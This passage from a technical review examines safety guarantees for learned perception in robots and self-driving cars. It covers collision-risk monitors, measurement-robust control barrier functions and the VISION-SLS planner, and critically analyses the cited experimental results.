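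Other researchers had already used conformal prediction to limit the errors of failure predictors. It needs less data than PAC-Bayes because the gap between its guarantee and actual performance shrinks as 1/N rather than 1/√N. It also requires only exchangeable data, while the PAC-Bayes proof requires independent draws. But its basic guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. In the toy example, with a target of 5% missed failures, Farid and colleagues found that the average met the target but many individual predictors missed more than 5%.

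PAC-Bayes limits the share of such unlucky cases to δ, and a smaller δ increases the penalty only slightly because it enters through a logarithm. In the illustration above, reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raises the penalty from 3.2 to 3.5 percentage points. Farid and colleagues consider it difficult to repair conformal prediction in the corresponding way. This seems too pessimistic for the split version, since a builder with independent data can choose a higher rank.

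Both guarantees depend on new environments coming from the same source as the old ones. The drone experiments met this condition unusually well because their depth images were generated from motion-capture measurements of the positions of the drone and all obstacles, so there was no glare, fog or sensor noise. A second experiment used a real camera on a robot arm that picked up mugs. For a policy of medium quality, the limit on wrong predictions was 13.0%, and the predictor was wrong in 4 of 30 real trials, or 13.3%. The difference is well within chance, but 30 trials are too few to show much about whether a guarantee from simulation holds on a real robot.

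### Predicting collisions from a planner's internal features

The drone's predictor received its own images. Reusing features the driving network has already produced takes less computation. Xiong, Liu and colleagues did this in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* for four networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. They followed a design that Koopman and Michael Wagner proposed in 2016, in which one component drives and a separate one checks the result.

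Training such a network includes a loss that penalizes plans for coming too close to other road users. The monitor, RiskMonitor, learns to predict whether this loss is above zero, while the driving network stays frozen. RiskMonitor-T uses only the network's internal features for the plan and for each detected road user. RiskMonitor-G also uses the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users.

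The first test used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. It counted a plan as a collision if the planned path came within 1 metre of a road user. By this definition, 8.1% of the plans by UniAD, one of the four networks, were collisions. The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen colliding plan as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. The table also gives precision, the share of alarms that are correct, when the alarm threshold is set to catch 50% or 70% of the collisions.

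| Method, applied to UniAD | AUROC | Precision at 50% caught | Precision at 70% caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 64.0 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 81.5 | 59.0 | 35.5 |
| RiskMonitor-T | 82.4 | 33.5 | 23.9 |
| RiskMonitor-G | 90.3 | 63.1 | 37.2 |

Monte Carlo dropout was only slightly better than random alarms, which would have a precision of 8.1%. It measured how much the end of the planned path varied when parts of the planner were switched off. This variation is a poor measure of collision risk because it can be high when the planner switches between two safe paths and low when it consistently picks a dangerous one.

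Each of the ensemble's five networks checked whether its own predictions of other road users overlapped the plan, and then voted. For UniAD, RiskMonitor-T was not significantly better than this vote. RiskMonitor-G was significantly better, by 8.7 points in AUROC (95% interval 5.2 to 12.3), but its advantage nearly disappears at the thresholds in the table. When set to catch 70% of collisions, both RiskMonitor-G and the ensemble give nearly two false alarms for every correct one, and RiskMonitor-G flags about one safe plan in ten. For VAD, another of the four driving networks, RiskMonitor-G beat the ensemble by much more, 20.7 points.

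Xiong and colleagues' second test examined whether a car could avoid collisions by acting on the alarms. They ran this closed-loop test in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates new camera images from real scenes as the car moves and adds a vehicle on a collision course. When the predicted risk was high, the car braked to a standstill. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with RiskMonitor-G and to 26.5% with RiskMonitor-T. Xiong and colleagues also mention two failure detectors from 2026 that have been evaluated only on fixed test sets, one for vision-language models and one for classifiers that combine several kinds of input.

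This is good evidence that the alarms often came early enough to help. It is weaker evidence about ordinary driving, because braking is usually right in scenes designed to end in a collision. About half of the NeuroNCAP samples were collisions, and RiskMonitor-G detected half of them with a precision of 95%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 2.7%. At the same rates, precision would be 62% if 8% of plans led to a collision, which is almost exactly the precision the monitor achieved on nuScenes. If one plan in 10,000 led to a collision, there would be more than 500 false alarms for each correct one.

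The monitor also depends on the perception it is supposed to check. RiskMonitor-G scores each road user that the driving network has detected. If glare hides a stopped car and the network never detects it, the car gets no score, and an alarm has to come from any traces of it in the other features. NHTSA describes this situation in the additional Tesla crashes, where FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. A separate radar or an image-quality check would not depend on the network detecting the car.

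## A safety filter that allows for a fixed perception error

A runtime monitor checks whether to trust perception. A controller can instead assume that any estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount and use only commands that are safe for every error within that limit. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this with a safety filter. Its guarantee depends on a worst-case bound, ε, on the perception error.

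### The ordinary barrier condition

Let x be the robot's state and u its command, such as a speed or a motor torque. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. For a robot driving straight at a wall, h can be the distance d to the wall.

In the systems that Dean and colleagues consider, h changes at the rate

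a(x) + b(x)·u.

Here a(x) is the part of the change that happens whatever the command is, and b(x) is the effect of each unit of command. The ordinary barrier condition is

a(x) + b(x)·u + k·h(x) ≥ 0,

where k is a positive gain. (The paper also allows other increasing functions of h in place of k·h.) The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. A robot that starts with h = h₀ and always satisfies the condition still has h ≥ h₀·exp(−kt) after time t, so h never becomes negative. If a suitable command exists for every safe state, h is a control barrier function. At each step, the filter picks the command closest to the controller's choice that satisfies the condition.

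For the robot and the wall, the command is the forward speed v. The distance shrinks at that speed, so a = 0 and b = −1, and the condition becomes v ≤ k·d. With a gain of 1 per second and a distance of 2 metres, the speed limit is 2.0 m/s.

### The margin for an error of up to ε

The filter has only an estimate x̂ that differs from x by at most ε, so it can evaluate the condition only at x̂. The margin must cover the largest possible difference between the condition's values at x̂ and x.

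This difference depends on how quickly the three terms change with the state. A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a function changes per unit of change in its input. Let L_a, L_b and L_h be the Lipschitz constants of a(x), b(x) and k·h(x). Moving from x̂ to x changes the first term by at most L_a·ε, the second by at most L_b·ε·‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the command, and the third by at most L_h·ε. The true condition therefore holds whenever

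a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u + k·h(x̂) ≥ ε·(L_a + L_h + L_b·‖u‖).

This is the measurement-robust condition. When ε is zero, it reduces to the ordinary one.

In the wall example, a and b are constant, so L_a and L_b are zero. The term k·d changes by k per metre, so L_h = k. The condition becomes

v ≤ k·(d̂ − ε),

where d̂ is the estimated distance. With an estimate of 2 metres and an error of up to 0.3 metres, the speed limit falls from 2.0 to 1.7 m/s. The filter treats the wall as 0.3 metres closer than it appears.

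Suppose perception always overestimates the distance by 0.3 metres. Under the ordinary filter, the robot can hit the wall at 0.3 m/s, because the filter still permits that speed when the true distance is zero. The robust filter stops the robot at the wall. If the overestimate is 0.5 metres, the robust filter's guarantee no longer applies, and the robot can hit the wall at 0.2 m/s. In this simple case, a small violation of the bound leads to a slow collision, but the theorem gives no general limit on the damage.

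### When no command is good enough

If ε is 2.5 metres and the estimate is still 2 metres, the speed limit is −0.5 m/s, so the robot has to reverse even though the wall may be 4.5 metres away. If it can't reverse, or if something is behind it, no available command satisfies the condition.

Because of the term L_b·‖u‖, a stronger command doesn't always help. Suppose b(x̂) is 0.2 and can change by 1 per unit of state. With an error of 0.3, the true effect of the command could be −0.1, so a command meant to move the robot away from danger might move it closer. Making the command stronger would increase the margin faster than it increases h.

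Dean and colleagues show that a suitable command exists if either of two inequalities holds:

- ε < ‖b(x̂)‖ / L_b, so the command certainly works in the intended direction, or
- ε < (a(x̂) + k·h(x̂)) / (L_a + L_h), so a command of zero is already safe enough.

The first assumes that commands can be as large as necessary, which real motors don't allow. Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition with a large penalty in the optimisation. The filter then always returns a command, but that command may not be safe.

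### A simulated Segway

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway. The safe set limits a combination of the Segway's pitch angle and pitch rate. If the Segway starts close enough to its balance point and stays in the set, it never tips beyond a chosen angle. In the first test, they subtracted a constant 0.2 from the measured pitch. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust filter kept it inside.

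The second test used learned perception. A fixed virtual camera took 15 images of the Segway per second, and a model estimated the Segway's position and pitch from each one. The model used kernel ridge regression rather than a neural network, so it based each estimate on how similar the new image was to the training images. It learned from 800 images covering a grid of positions and pitch angles. The labels came from simulated motion sensors, with added random noise of standard deviation 0.1.

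Starting from the same state, the Segway again left the safe set with the ordinary filter and stayed inside it with the robust filter, which used ε = 0.2. Better perception does not explain the robust filter's success, because the largest estimation error was 0.201 in its run and 0.183 in the ordinary filter's.

This shows that the margin can matter, but the theorem does not strictly apply. The error of 0.201 is slightly above the assumed limit. Dean and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points, which can miss a steeper slope between those points and make the margin too small. The published comparison shows only one run per filter, so it provides little evidence of how often either would fail.

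### Getting ε from training data

For a learned model, the hard part is to justify ε. Dean and colleagues tie it to how densely the training data cover the states in which the robot will operate. Their error bound at a state x has the form

error ≤ M·r + s/√n,

where n is the number of training examples whose states lie within a radius r of x, s reflects the noise in their labels, and M describes the smoothness of the relationship between states and images. The motivation is a simple model that averages the labels of the training images most similar to the new one. The first term allows for the fact that those images come from slightly different states, and the second for noise that averaging has not removed.

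Suppose M = 2, r = 0.05 metres, s = 0.8 metres and n = 16. The bound is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 metres, the value in the wall example. Four times as many images would reduce it to 0.2 metres. The robot needs the most training images where the barrier condition allows the least error, so an evenly spaced grid isn't the most efficient choice.

Dense coverage becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. The Segway's 800 images covered two quantities, with about 28 values of each. Covering the six quantities that describe a drone's position and orientation at the same density would take 800³ images, or about 500 million.

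Dean and colleagues call the formula a simplified model, and it is not a proved bound for an arbitrary neural network. The result behind it concerns the averaging method and holds with high probability for one fixed image. They note that extending it to a whole region is difficult. Learning theory more often bounds the average error, which is not enough here because a single large error can cause a collision.

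### An occluder's edge and a blank wall

M is the product of two Lipschitz constants. One limits how much the image changes when the state changes slightly, and the other limits how much the state can differ between similar images. Occlusion makes the first limit harder to satisfy, and low texture can make the second impossible to satisfy.

Suppose a robot's camera is half a metre from the edge of a cabinet, and a post 9 centimetres wide stands behind the cabinet, 5 metres from the camera. If the robot moves 1 centimetre sideways, its line of sight past the edge sweeps 9 centimetres at the post's distance, which can reveal the whole post. Training images taken 5 centimetres apart may show the post only completely hidden or completely visible. M has to be much larger to cover this change. If M rises from 2 to 40, the first term of the bound grows from 0.1 to 2 metres, and bringing it back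 to 0.1 metres would require a radius of 2.5 millimetres.

The actual error may grow less than this. If only the robot's own position has to be estimated, the rest of the image may still show it clearly, and the bound is too loose. But if the state also includes the post's position, the image contains no information about that position while the post is hidden.

Dean and colleagues rule out that second situation by assuming that each image corresponds to exactly one state. A blank white wall also breaks this assumption if it fills the view and looks identical from 1 metre and from 3 metres. Any model that uses only the image must then give the same distance estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong by at least 1 metre in one of the two cases.

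The safety proof requires only a valid ε, even when an image could come from several states, so engineers could choose an ε large enough to cover the ambiguity. But if the wall looks the same from anywhere between 0 and 5 metres, the best single estimate is 2.5 metres with an error of up to 2.5 metres, so the speed limit is zero. The robot is safe but can't approach the wall. To approach it, the robot needs another sensor or a memory of earlier images. Dean and colleagues leave such memory, for example in a Kalman filter, to future work.

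### Fixed bounds on real robots

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a real Segway heading for a wall of boxes at 1 m/s. It was meant to stay behind a line 2 metres from its starting point. A camera with commercial tracking software estimated its position, and the researchers chose an ε of 0.4 metres after comparing such estimates with motion-capture data. With the ordinary filter, the Segway's estimated position stayed behind the line, but its real position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both positions stayed behind the line.

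The wall formula assumes that a robot can change its speed instantly, but a Segway has to tilt before it can brake. Cosner and colleagues therefore made the filter simulate a backup controller that returns the Segway to upright balance. The filter permits only states from which this controller could still keep the Segway behind the line. This accounts for the Segway's dynamics, but the 0.4-metre limit still comes from measurements.

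In *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian (2026) used a radar that measures both the distance to an object and the speed at which that distance changes. They added up limits on the errors in distance, approach speed, direction and the robot's own speed to get a margin of 0.258 m/s. Several of these limits follow from the radar's resolution. With this margin, a gain of 1 per second and a required distance of 0.5 metres, a four-legged robot should stop 0.758 metres from an obstacle. In ten trials it stopped at 0.777 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 0.015 metres.

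In simulations with moving obstacles, the robot came within 0.5 metres of the obstacle in all 508 encounters without the margin and in 2 with it. Even the slightest breach counted, so these encounters were not necessarily collisions. Mootz and colleagues excluded another 52 encounters in which the obstacle approached too fast for the robot to retreat.

Their guarantee requires the radar to detect the obstacle continuously. When they lowered the detection probability to 60% per frame, the number of breaches rose from 2 to 7. A camera that misses a partly hidden pedestrian causes the same problem, because the filter has no estimated position to add a margin to.

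### Margins that adapt

A fixed error bound ε has to cover the worst image, so it makes the robot more cautious than necessary on the others. Engineers can let the bound vary with the robot's location or accept one that holds only with a stated probability. Some researchers have changed the filter's margin instead.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) replaces the error-based margin with one that has two adjustable constants. The guarantee covers only small errors in the state. Larger constants generally give more protection, but if they are too large, tiny changes in the estimate make the commands fluctuate sharply.

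In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) trained a neural network to set the margin from the estimated state and its error limits. They first trained it to imitate a slower filter that searches for the worst case in part of the condition, then adjusted the network in simulated runs to avoid collisions with as little intervention as possible. The table shows their results for a simulated drone flying around an obstacle, with 1,000 flights per filter at the higher of two reported error levels.

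| Filter | Collisions | Too slow to reach goal | Computing time per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Two constants, both 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Two constants, both 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| One command safe for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst-case search in part of the condition | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

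The fourth filter can cause hesitation in front of an obstacle because passing on the left is correct for some possible positions and passing on the right is correct for others. The learned margin avoids this, but it has no formal guarantee. Rober and colleagues did not include the 2020 filter in the comparison, but they warn that a valid barrier of that kind may be hard or impossible to find as errors grow.

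The researchers also tested the learned margin on a real four-legged robot that estimated its position from its own movements. The robot underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 centimetres. With the learned margin, the robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs, compared with seven of ten with the ordinary filter, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The method also still required them to specify how large the errors might be.

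In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) address perception errors without a known bound. They argue that a fixed ε can fail when a network receives unfamiliar input, so they replace it with a multiple of the network's estimated uncertainty. They set the multiple much as scaled conformal prediction does, but use the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in the calibration set. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to unfamiliar inputs, because they are not exchangeable with that set.

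They trained a network to locate small round obstacles from a simulated car's laser scans, then tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars. One version estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of networks. The other used SCOD, which compares a new input with a compact summary of what the network learned from its training data. Each column covers 1,000 runs.

| | Ordinary filter | With SCOD | With ensemble |
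| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collided | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| True distance within the bound | – | 20.6% | 70.3% |

In the last row, which uses SCOD, the bound failed to contain the true distance about four times in five, so the premise of the 2020 theorem was usually false. The car still avoided the obstacles, perhaps because the errors were often in a harmless direction or the filter had more margin than it needed. Neither is certain to be true in another setting, so the absence of collisions does not prove that the system is safe.

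Yun and Azizan also exclude calibration examples with unusual uncertainty values before computing the largest ratio. Some of these are particularly dangerous cases in which the network was very confident but wrong. Keeping all the examples more than doubled the multiple for distance, and the share of SCOD runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot used camera images to avoid a cube in a washed-out scene meant to resemble dense fog. The robot hit the cube in 97 of 100 runs under the ordinary filter and in none under either adaptive version. The controller was set up to steer towards the cube and had no destination, so the test can't measure how often the wider margin would stop the robot from doing useful work.

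## Control from DINOv2 features with an error bound that varies by place

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses an error bound b(x) that depends on the robot's state x, and its planner takes this bound into account when choosing a path. The main example is a simulated car that has to cross a car park under an overhead camera. A nearly opaque cover hides the middle of the car park, so the car can either drive under the cover, where it is barely visible to the camera, or go around.

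VISION-SLS comes with a proof that the car keeps to all its limits for the whole planned drive if its perception errors stay within b(x) and two further conditions hold. The proof does not show that the errors stay within b(x), which is fitted to sample images. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020) had already combined learned perception with a robust controller for linear systems, and its guarantee rests on smoothness assumptions. VISION-SLS handles nonlinear motion and takes its features from DINOv2, which held up comparatively well on partly hidden objects in PoseBench.

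### Three numbers per image

A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, far too many to plan with. DINOv2 turns the image into features, and a small network p compresses these into a short list. For the car, the list has three numbers. A matrix C predicts the same list from the car's true state x, which consists of two position coordinates, heading and speed. Training on 300,000 rendered images with known states adjusts p and C together so that

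p(features) ≈ C·x.

Agreement alone is a poor goal. If p always returned zeros and C contained only zeros, the two sides would agree perfectly and the list would be useless. The training loss therefore has a second term:

‖p(features) − C·x‖ − λ·σ.

Here λ is a positive weight and σ measures how well the state can be determined from successive lists. To compute σ, the program starts from some state, simulates several steps with known commands and collects the predicted lists. It then finds the small change in the starting state that alters this collection the least. σ is the size of that alteration per unit of change in the starting state. If σ is zero, the car's state can change in some way that does not affect the lists, and no controller could correct for it.

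One list is not enough to determine the car's speed, because a still image doesn't show it. Consecutive images can, because they are 0.15 seconds apart, so a car going 1 m/s faster appears 15 centimetres further along in the next image. In the matrix that training produced for the car, the entries for speed are all zero. The other entries form almost exactly a rotation, so the three numbers are mixtures of position and heading, and a controller can recover both position coordinates and the heading from them. If each number is wrong by at most 0.05, the position computed from a single image is wrong by at most 6 centimetres along one axis and 8 along the other.

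Leeman and colleagues argue against the more common approach of training the compression to reconstruct the image. Compression trained this way often keeps whatever is visually prominent, including details that don't matter for control, which loosens the error bound.

### Fitting the bound

Once p and C are fixed, the remaining error is easy to measure on images with known states. For each calibration image i, the residual rᵢ is the largest of the three absolute differences between p(features) and C·xᵢ. The bound b(x) is a polynomial, which for the car depends only on the two position coordinates and has ten coefficients. The fit chooses the coefficients β to minimise

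Σᵢ b(xᵢ) + μ·Σᵢ ξᵢ + γ·‖β‖²,

subject to b(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0. The first sum keeps the bound low and the last term keeps it smooth. The slack ξᵢ lets the bound pass below an outlier, at a price of μ per unit.

The choice of μ largely determines how many errors exceed the bound. Suppose b is a constant, there are N calibration images and γ is zero. Raising b slightly adds N times the increase to the fitting objective and subtracts μ times the increase for each residual still above b. These balance when about 1/μ of the residuals lie above b. With μ = 100, the fit therefore leaves about 1% of the calibration images uncovered by design. It covers all of them only if μ is larger than N, and even then coverage of other images isn't guaranteed. This kind of fit is called quantile regression. Unlike conformal prediction, it has no built-in correction for a small sample.

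Leeman and colleagues measured the coverage of the car's bound on 500 randomly chosen states.

| Calibration images | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 91.4% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 99% | 99% |

Fifty images give a useful bound, but increasing the number from 500 to 1,500 made no measurable difference. This could be because the remaining misses come from the slack, but the table isn't enough to confirm this. Five misses in 500 give a coverage of 99%, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.7% to 99.7%.

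The bound b(x) varies with the car's position but not with the image. If the lens gets dirty or a van parks in the camera's line of sight, the errors may grow while b(x) stays the same, and engineers would have to collect new calibration images. In the preprint, Leeman and colleagues wrote that a "new" environment requires only recalibrating the bound. In the published version, they limited this claim to a "similar" environment, which is easier to defend because p may also fail in surroundings very different from its training images.

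### System level synthesis

A robot following a straight line shows how the planner uses the bound. At every step, something pushes the robot sideways by up to 5 centimetres, and the robot corrects half of the deviation it perceives. The effect of each push therefore halves at every step, so the effects of all earlier pushes add up to at most 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 centimetres. A perception error changes the correction by half the error's size, and this effect also halves at every step, so errors of up to b add at most b/2 + b/4 + b/8 + … = b. If b is 5 centimetres, the robot always stays within 15 centimetres of the line. If b is 15 centimetres, it stays within 25. Without corrections, 30 pushes could carry it 1.5 metres away.

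In control engineering, a tube is the region around the planned path that contains every state the robot could reach. A good controller keeps the tube narrow, but it is difficult to find such a controller by adjusting the correction rule directly. If the robot corrects a fraction K of its deviation at each step, a fraction (1 − K)ⁿ of a push's effect remains after n further steps. With many such correction fractions, the worst case is a complicated function of all of them.

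System level synthesis avoids this by treating the effects as the unknowns. The planner fills in a table, Φ, of how strongly each push and each perception error at step j affects the state and the command at every later step k. A set of linear equations rules out tables that no controller could produce, and a formula converts the finished table into a correction rule. The worst case is then a sum of absolute values of table entries. For linear motion and a given path, this makes the problem convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall.

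Each limit on the car has the form c·(x, u) + d ≤ 0, where u is the command. For example, "the first position coordinate must not exceed 0.5 metres" becomes x₁ − 0.5 ≤ 0. The plan has to satisfy a stricter version, the tightened constraint:

c·(zₖ, vₖ) + d + Σⱼ ( ‖c·Φʷₖⱼ·Wⱼ‖₁ + ‖c·Φᵉₖⱼ·Bⱼ‖₁ ) ≤ 0, with j from 0 to k.

The symbols have these meanings:

- zₖ and vₖ are the planned state and command at step k.
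- Φʷₖⱼ is the effect at step k of a disturbance to the motion at step j, and Φᵉₖⱼ is the effect of a perception error at step j.
- Wⱼ is the largest disturbance allowed for at step j, and Bⱼ is the largest perception error, which comes from b(x).
- ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, which is the worst case over all errors within these limits.

The sum over j is the margin. In the line example, it would be 15 centimetres, so the planned path would have to stay at least that far from a wall.

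The real car won't be exactly at the planned state, and b may be larger where it is. Its dynamics are also nonlinear, while the table Φ assumes they are linear. Wⱼ and Bⱼ must therefore cover every state within a radius τⱼ of the plan, and a second set of inequalities keeps the deviations within these radii. A wider tube requires larger limits, which widen the tube further, so the solver improves the path, the table and the radii together over several rounds. Planning the car's 4.5-second drive this way took 3.6 seconds.

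The short proof shows that if disturbances, perception errors and the error of the straight-line approximation all stay within their bounds, the sum covers the worst case and the plan breaks no constraint before it ends. In the experiments, however, Leeman and colleagues left out the allowance for the straight-line approximation because the tubes worked well without it, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any of their nonlinear experiments. For the car, the omission is probably harmless. With deviations of the size they plot, the omitted terms move the car by about half a millimetre per step, while the plan already allows for disturbances of 10 millimetres. The omission may matter more in another of their tests, a backflip by a humanoid robot, because that movement is much less gentle.

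### Driving where the camera sees well

In the standard linear problem, engineers can design the state estimator and the controller separately because the amount of noise does not depend on where the robot goes. With an error bound b(x), the amount of noise depends on the robot's location. The planner's objective includes the size of the tube, so a detour through places with a small bound, which roboticists call information gathering, can be worthwhile. The detour does not improve the objective of a certainty-equivalent controller, which assumes perfect perception, or of a controller that uses the same bound everywhere.

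The light-dark benchmark isolates the effect. A simulated robot starts 2 metres from its goal and has to finish within 15 centimetres of it in both directions. Its position readings can be off by up to 8 centimetres on the direct line, but this error bound shrinks to zero along a line 2 metres to the side. VISION-SLS steered the robot towards the accurate region before bringing it back to the goal, and the robot finished within the required area in all runs, while the certainty-equivalent controller missed it in 9.87% of runs.

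The car behaved similarly. Its error bound ranged from about 0.015 in the open to about 0.15 under the cover. VISION-SLS planned a path around the covered area, while the certainty-equivalent path went through it. Leeman and colleagues report that the weighted size of the tubes was about a fifth smaller for VISION-SLS than for the certainty-equivalent plan (2,710 versus 3,410).

### 750 drives across the car park

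Leeman and colleagues compared VISION-SLS with two other controllers, using 15 random starting states and 50 random disturbance sequences for each. The certainty-equivalent controller computed its tubes only after planning its path. The non-robust controller steered toward places with good visibility but left no margins. A run succeeded if the car reached the goal area without a collision.

| | VISION-SLS | Certainty-equivalent | Non-robust |
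| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 98.53% | 93.47% | 48.13% |
| Broke a limit | 1.6% | 6.53% | 55.87% |

In 750 runs, VISION-SLS succeeded in 739 and broke a limit in 12, so at least one run reached the goal without a collision but broke another limit, such as the speed limit. The certainty-equivalent controller broke a limit in 49 runs. This difference would be convincing if the runs were independent, but runs from the same starting state are similar, so the evidence is closer to 15 separate cases than to 750.

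The non-robust controller, which looked for better views without leaving margins, did much worse than a controller that ignored visibility, so the margins appear to matter more than the information gathering. Leeman and colleagues also tested a barrier-function controller that avoids obstacles using a learned estimate of distance. It succeeded in 65.47% of runs and broke a limit in 27.93%, but they had replaced its original perception model with their own, so these results are weak evidence of how the original method performs.

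The theorem rules out the 12 violations, so in each of those runs either at least one of the theorem's conditions must have failed or the solver stopped before the plan fully met the tightened constraints. A perception error larger than b(x) is a plausible cause, but the published results don't identify the cause. The abstract on the conference website, under the earlier title *Seeing is Believing* (2026), still claims zero observed violations across trials, which the paper's own table contradicts.

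The occlusion in this test is also milder than in the Santa Monica collision, and of a different kind. The cover was 97% opaque, so the car was still faintly visible, and Leeman and colleagues leave total occlusion to future work. The cover obscured the controlled car itself. The planner knew every obstacle's position in advance, so the test did not cover avoiding a pedestrian the camera has not seen.

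### A quadrotor, a humanoid and three runs in an office

VISION-SLS had no violations in the other tests, but those tests provide less support for a bound that varies by place. In one, a simulated quadrotor flew through a cluttered space using its onboard camera. VISION-SLS and the certainty-equivalent controller both succeeded every time and broke no limits, while the non-robust controller broke a limit in 92.8% of runs. According to one sentence in the paper, the certainty-equivalent controller collided with obstacles, but the table and a later sentence in the same paragraph contradict this. The table is probably right, since the plans hardly differed. The weighted tube size was 3,120 for VISION-SLS and 3,130 for the certainty-equivalent controller, so a detour would have gained almost nothing.

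The humanoid test used no vision. To test whether the method can handle a robot whose state has 59 components, Leeman and colleagues gave the controller measurements of the joint angles and of the body's position and orientation, with a small, uniform error bound. The method kept a simulated backflip within its limits in every run. The certainty-equivalent controller did too, and it produced the same plan because the error bound was the same everywhere. Planning took 3.2 hours for 0.6 seconds of movement, and the model covered only the airborne part of the flip.

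In another simulation, a small racing car located itself with a laser scanner. VISION-SLS was safe in all runs, while an earlier method based on conformal prediction was safe in 93% in the same setting, according to its developers. This comparison is fairer than one with a modified competitor, but it again involved no camera.

The only physical test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which drove about 3.4 metres across an office with an onboard camera. Leeman and colleagues trained the compression network on just 1,096 images. The robot reached its goal and stayed within its tubes in all three runs, but three successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% at the 95% confidence level. Leeman and colleagues did not compare the controller with another one. They also used a constant bound of 0.05, so the test did not examine the place-dependent bound b(x).

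The constant bound of 0.05 covered 99.8% of the errors along the path, but it corresponds to a different position error than it did for the simulated car. The TurtleBot's matrix C is further from a rotation and is less sensitive to position in one direction. An error of 0.05 in each number allows a single-image position error of up to 19 centimetres along one axis and 33 along the other. The controller can reduce this error by combining several images with information about the robot's motion. Even so, engineers have to convert such bounds into metres before comparing them between robots.

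### Coverage of states and coverage of drives

The theorem needs the bound to hold at every step of a drive. The measured 99% is the share of single states at which it holds. A drive across the car park has 30 steps, and if misses were independent, the chance of a drive without any would be

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

About one drive in four would then contain an error that the proof does not cover. Because the 99% figure is uncertain, the chance of a drive without such an error could be anywhere between 50% and 91%. For 99% of drives to have no such error, the bound would have to hold at 99.97% of states.

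However, misses are not independent, because neighbouring images look alike and have similar errors. If the bound is too low in one corner of the car park, drives through that corner have several misses in a row and drives that avoid it have none. With a miss rate of 1% at each step, the chance of a drive without a miss can range from 70%, if no drive has more than one miss, to 99%, if misses always occur together.

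The 99% coverage also applies to states chosen at random, but the planner favors paths where b(x) is low. In some of these places the camera has a good view, so misses should be rarer. In others, b(x) may be low because the fit underestimated the error, which would make misses more common. Coverage along the planned path could therefore be better or worse than 99%, and has to be measured on that path. Leeman and colleagues report such a measurement for the TurtleBot but not for the car.

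An error outside the bound does not always cause a violation. The margin allows for the largest error within the bound at every step, in the most harmful direction, and real errors partly cancel. In the example of the robot on the line, suppose b is 5 centimetres and a single perception error reaches 10. The extra 5 centimetres shift the robot by 2.5 centimetres at the next step, and this shift halves at each step after that. The robot leaves the tube only if it was already within 2.5 centimetres of the edge, and leaving the tube causes a violation only if an obstacle or another limit lies just outside. If the error stays at 10 centimetres for many steps, the extra deviation approaches the full 5 centimetres. A given number of errors outside the bound affects fewer drives when they occur in a row than when they are scattered, but is more dangerous in the drives it affects.

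These points help explain why the car broke a limit in only 1.6% of its drives, a figure measured in one car park with one cover.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap between covering individual states and covering a whole drive. It also starts from the observation that perception error depends on the state, for instance because images blur at high speed. A common way to cover a whole drive is to divide the permitted miss rate by the number of steps. For 95% coverage over 30 steps, each step may then miss only once in 600 cases. This requires at least 599 calibration examples per step and tends to produce very wide bounds.

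Geng and colleagues instead divide the state space into regions and use conformal prediction to set a separate error bound for each. A search algorithm chooses the regions, and the method distributes the permitted misses among them so that the guarantee holds for the whole drive. They tested it on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley using images, and on a small racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases the computed sets of reachable states were significantly smaller than with bounds that vary only over time. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), an earlier version of this work, reported the same result for the car in the valley. The method checks a given controller, whereas VISION-SLS designs one.

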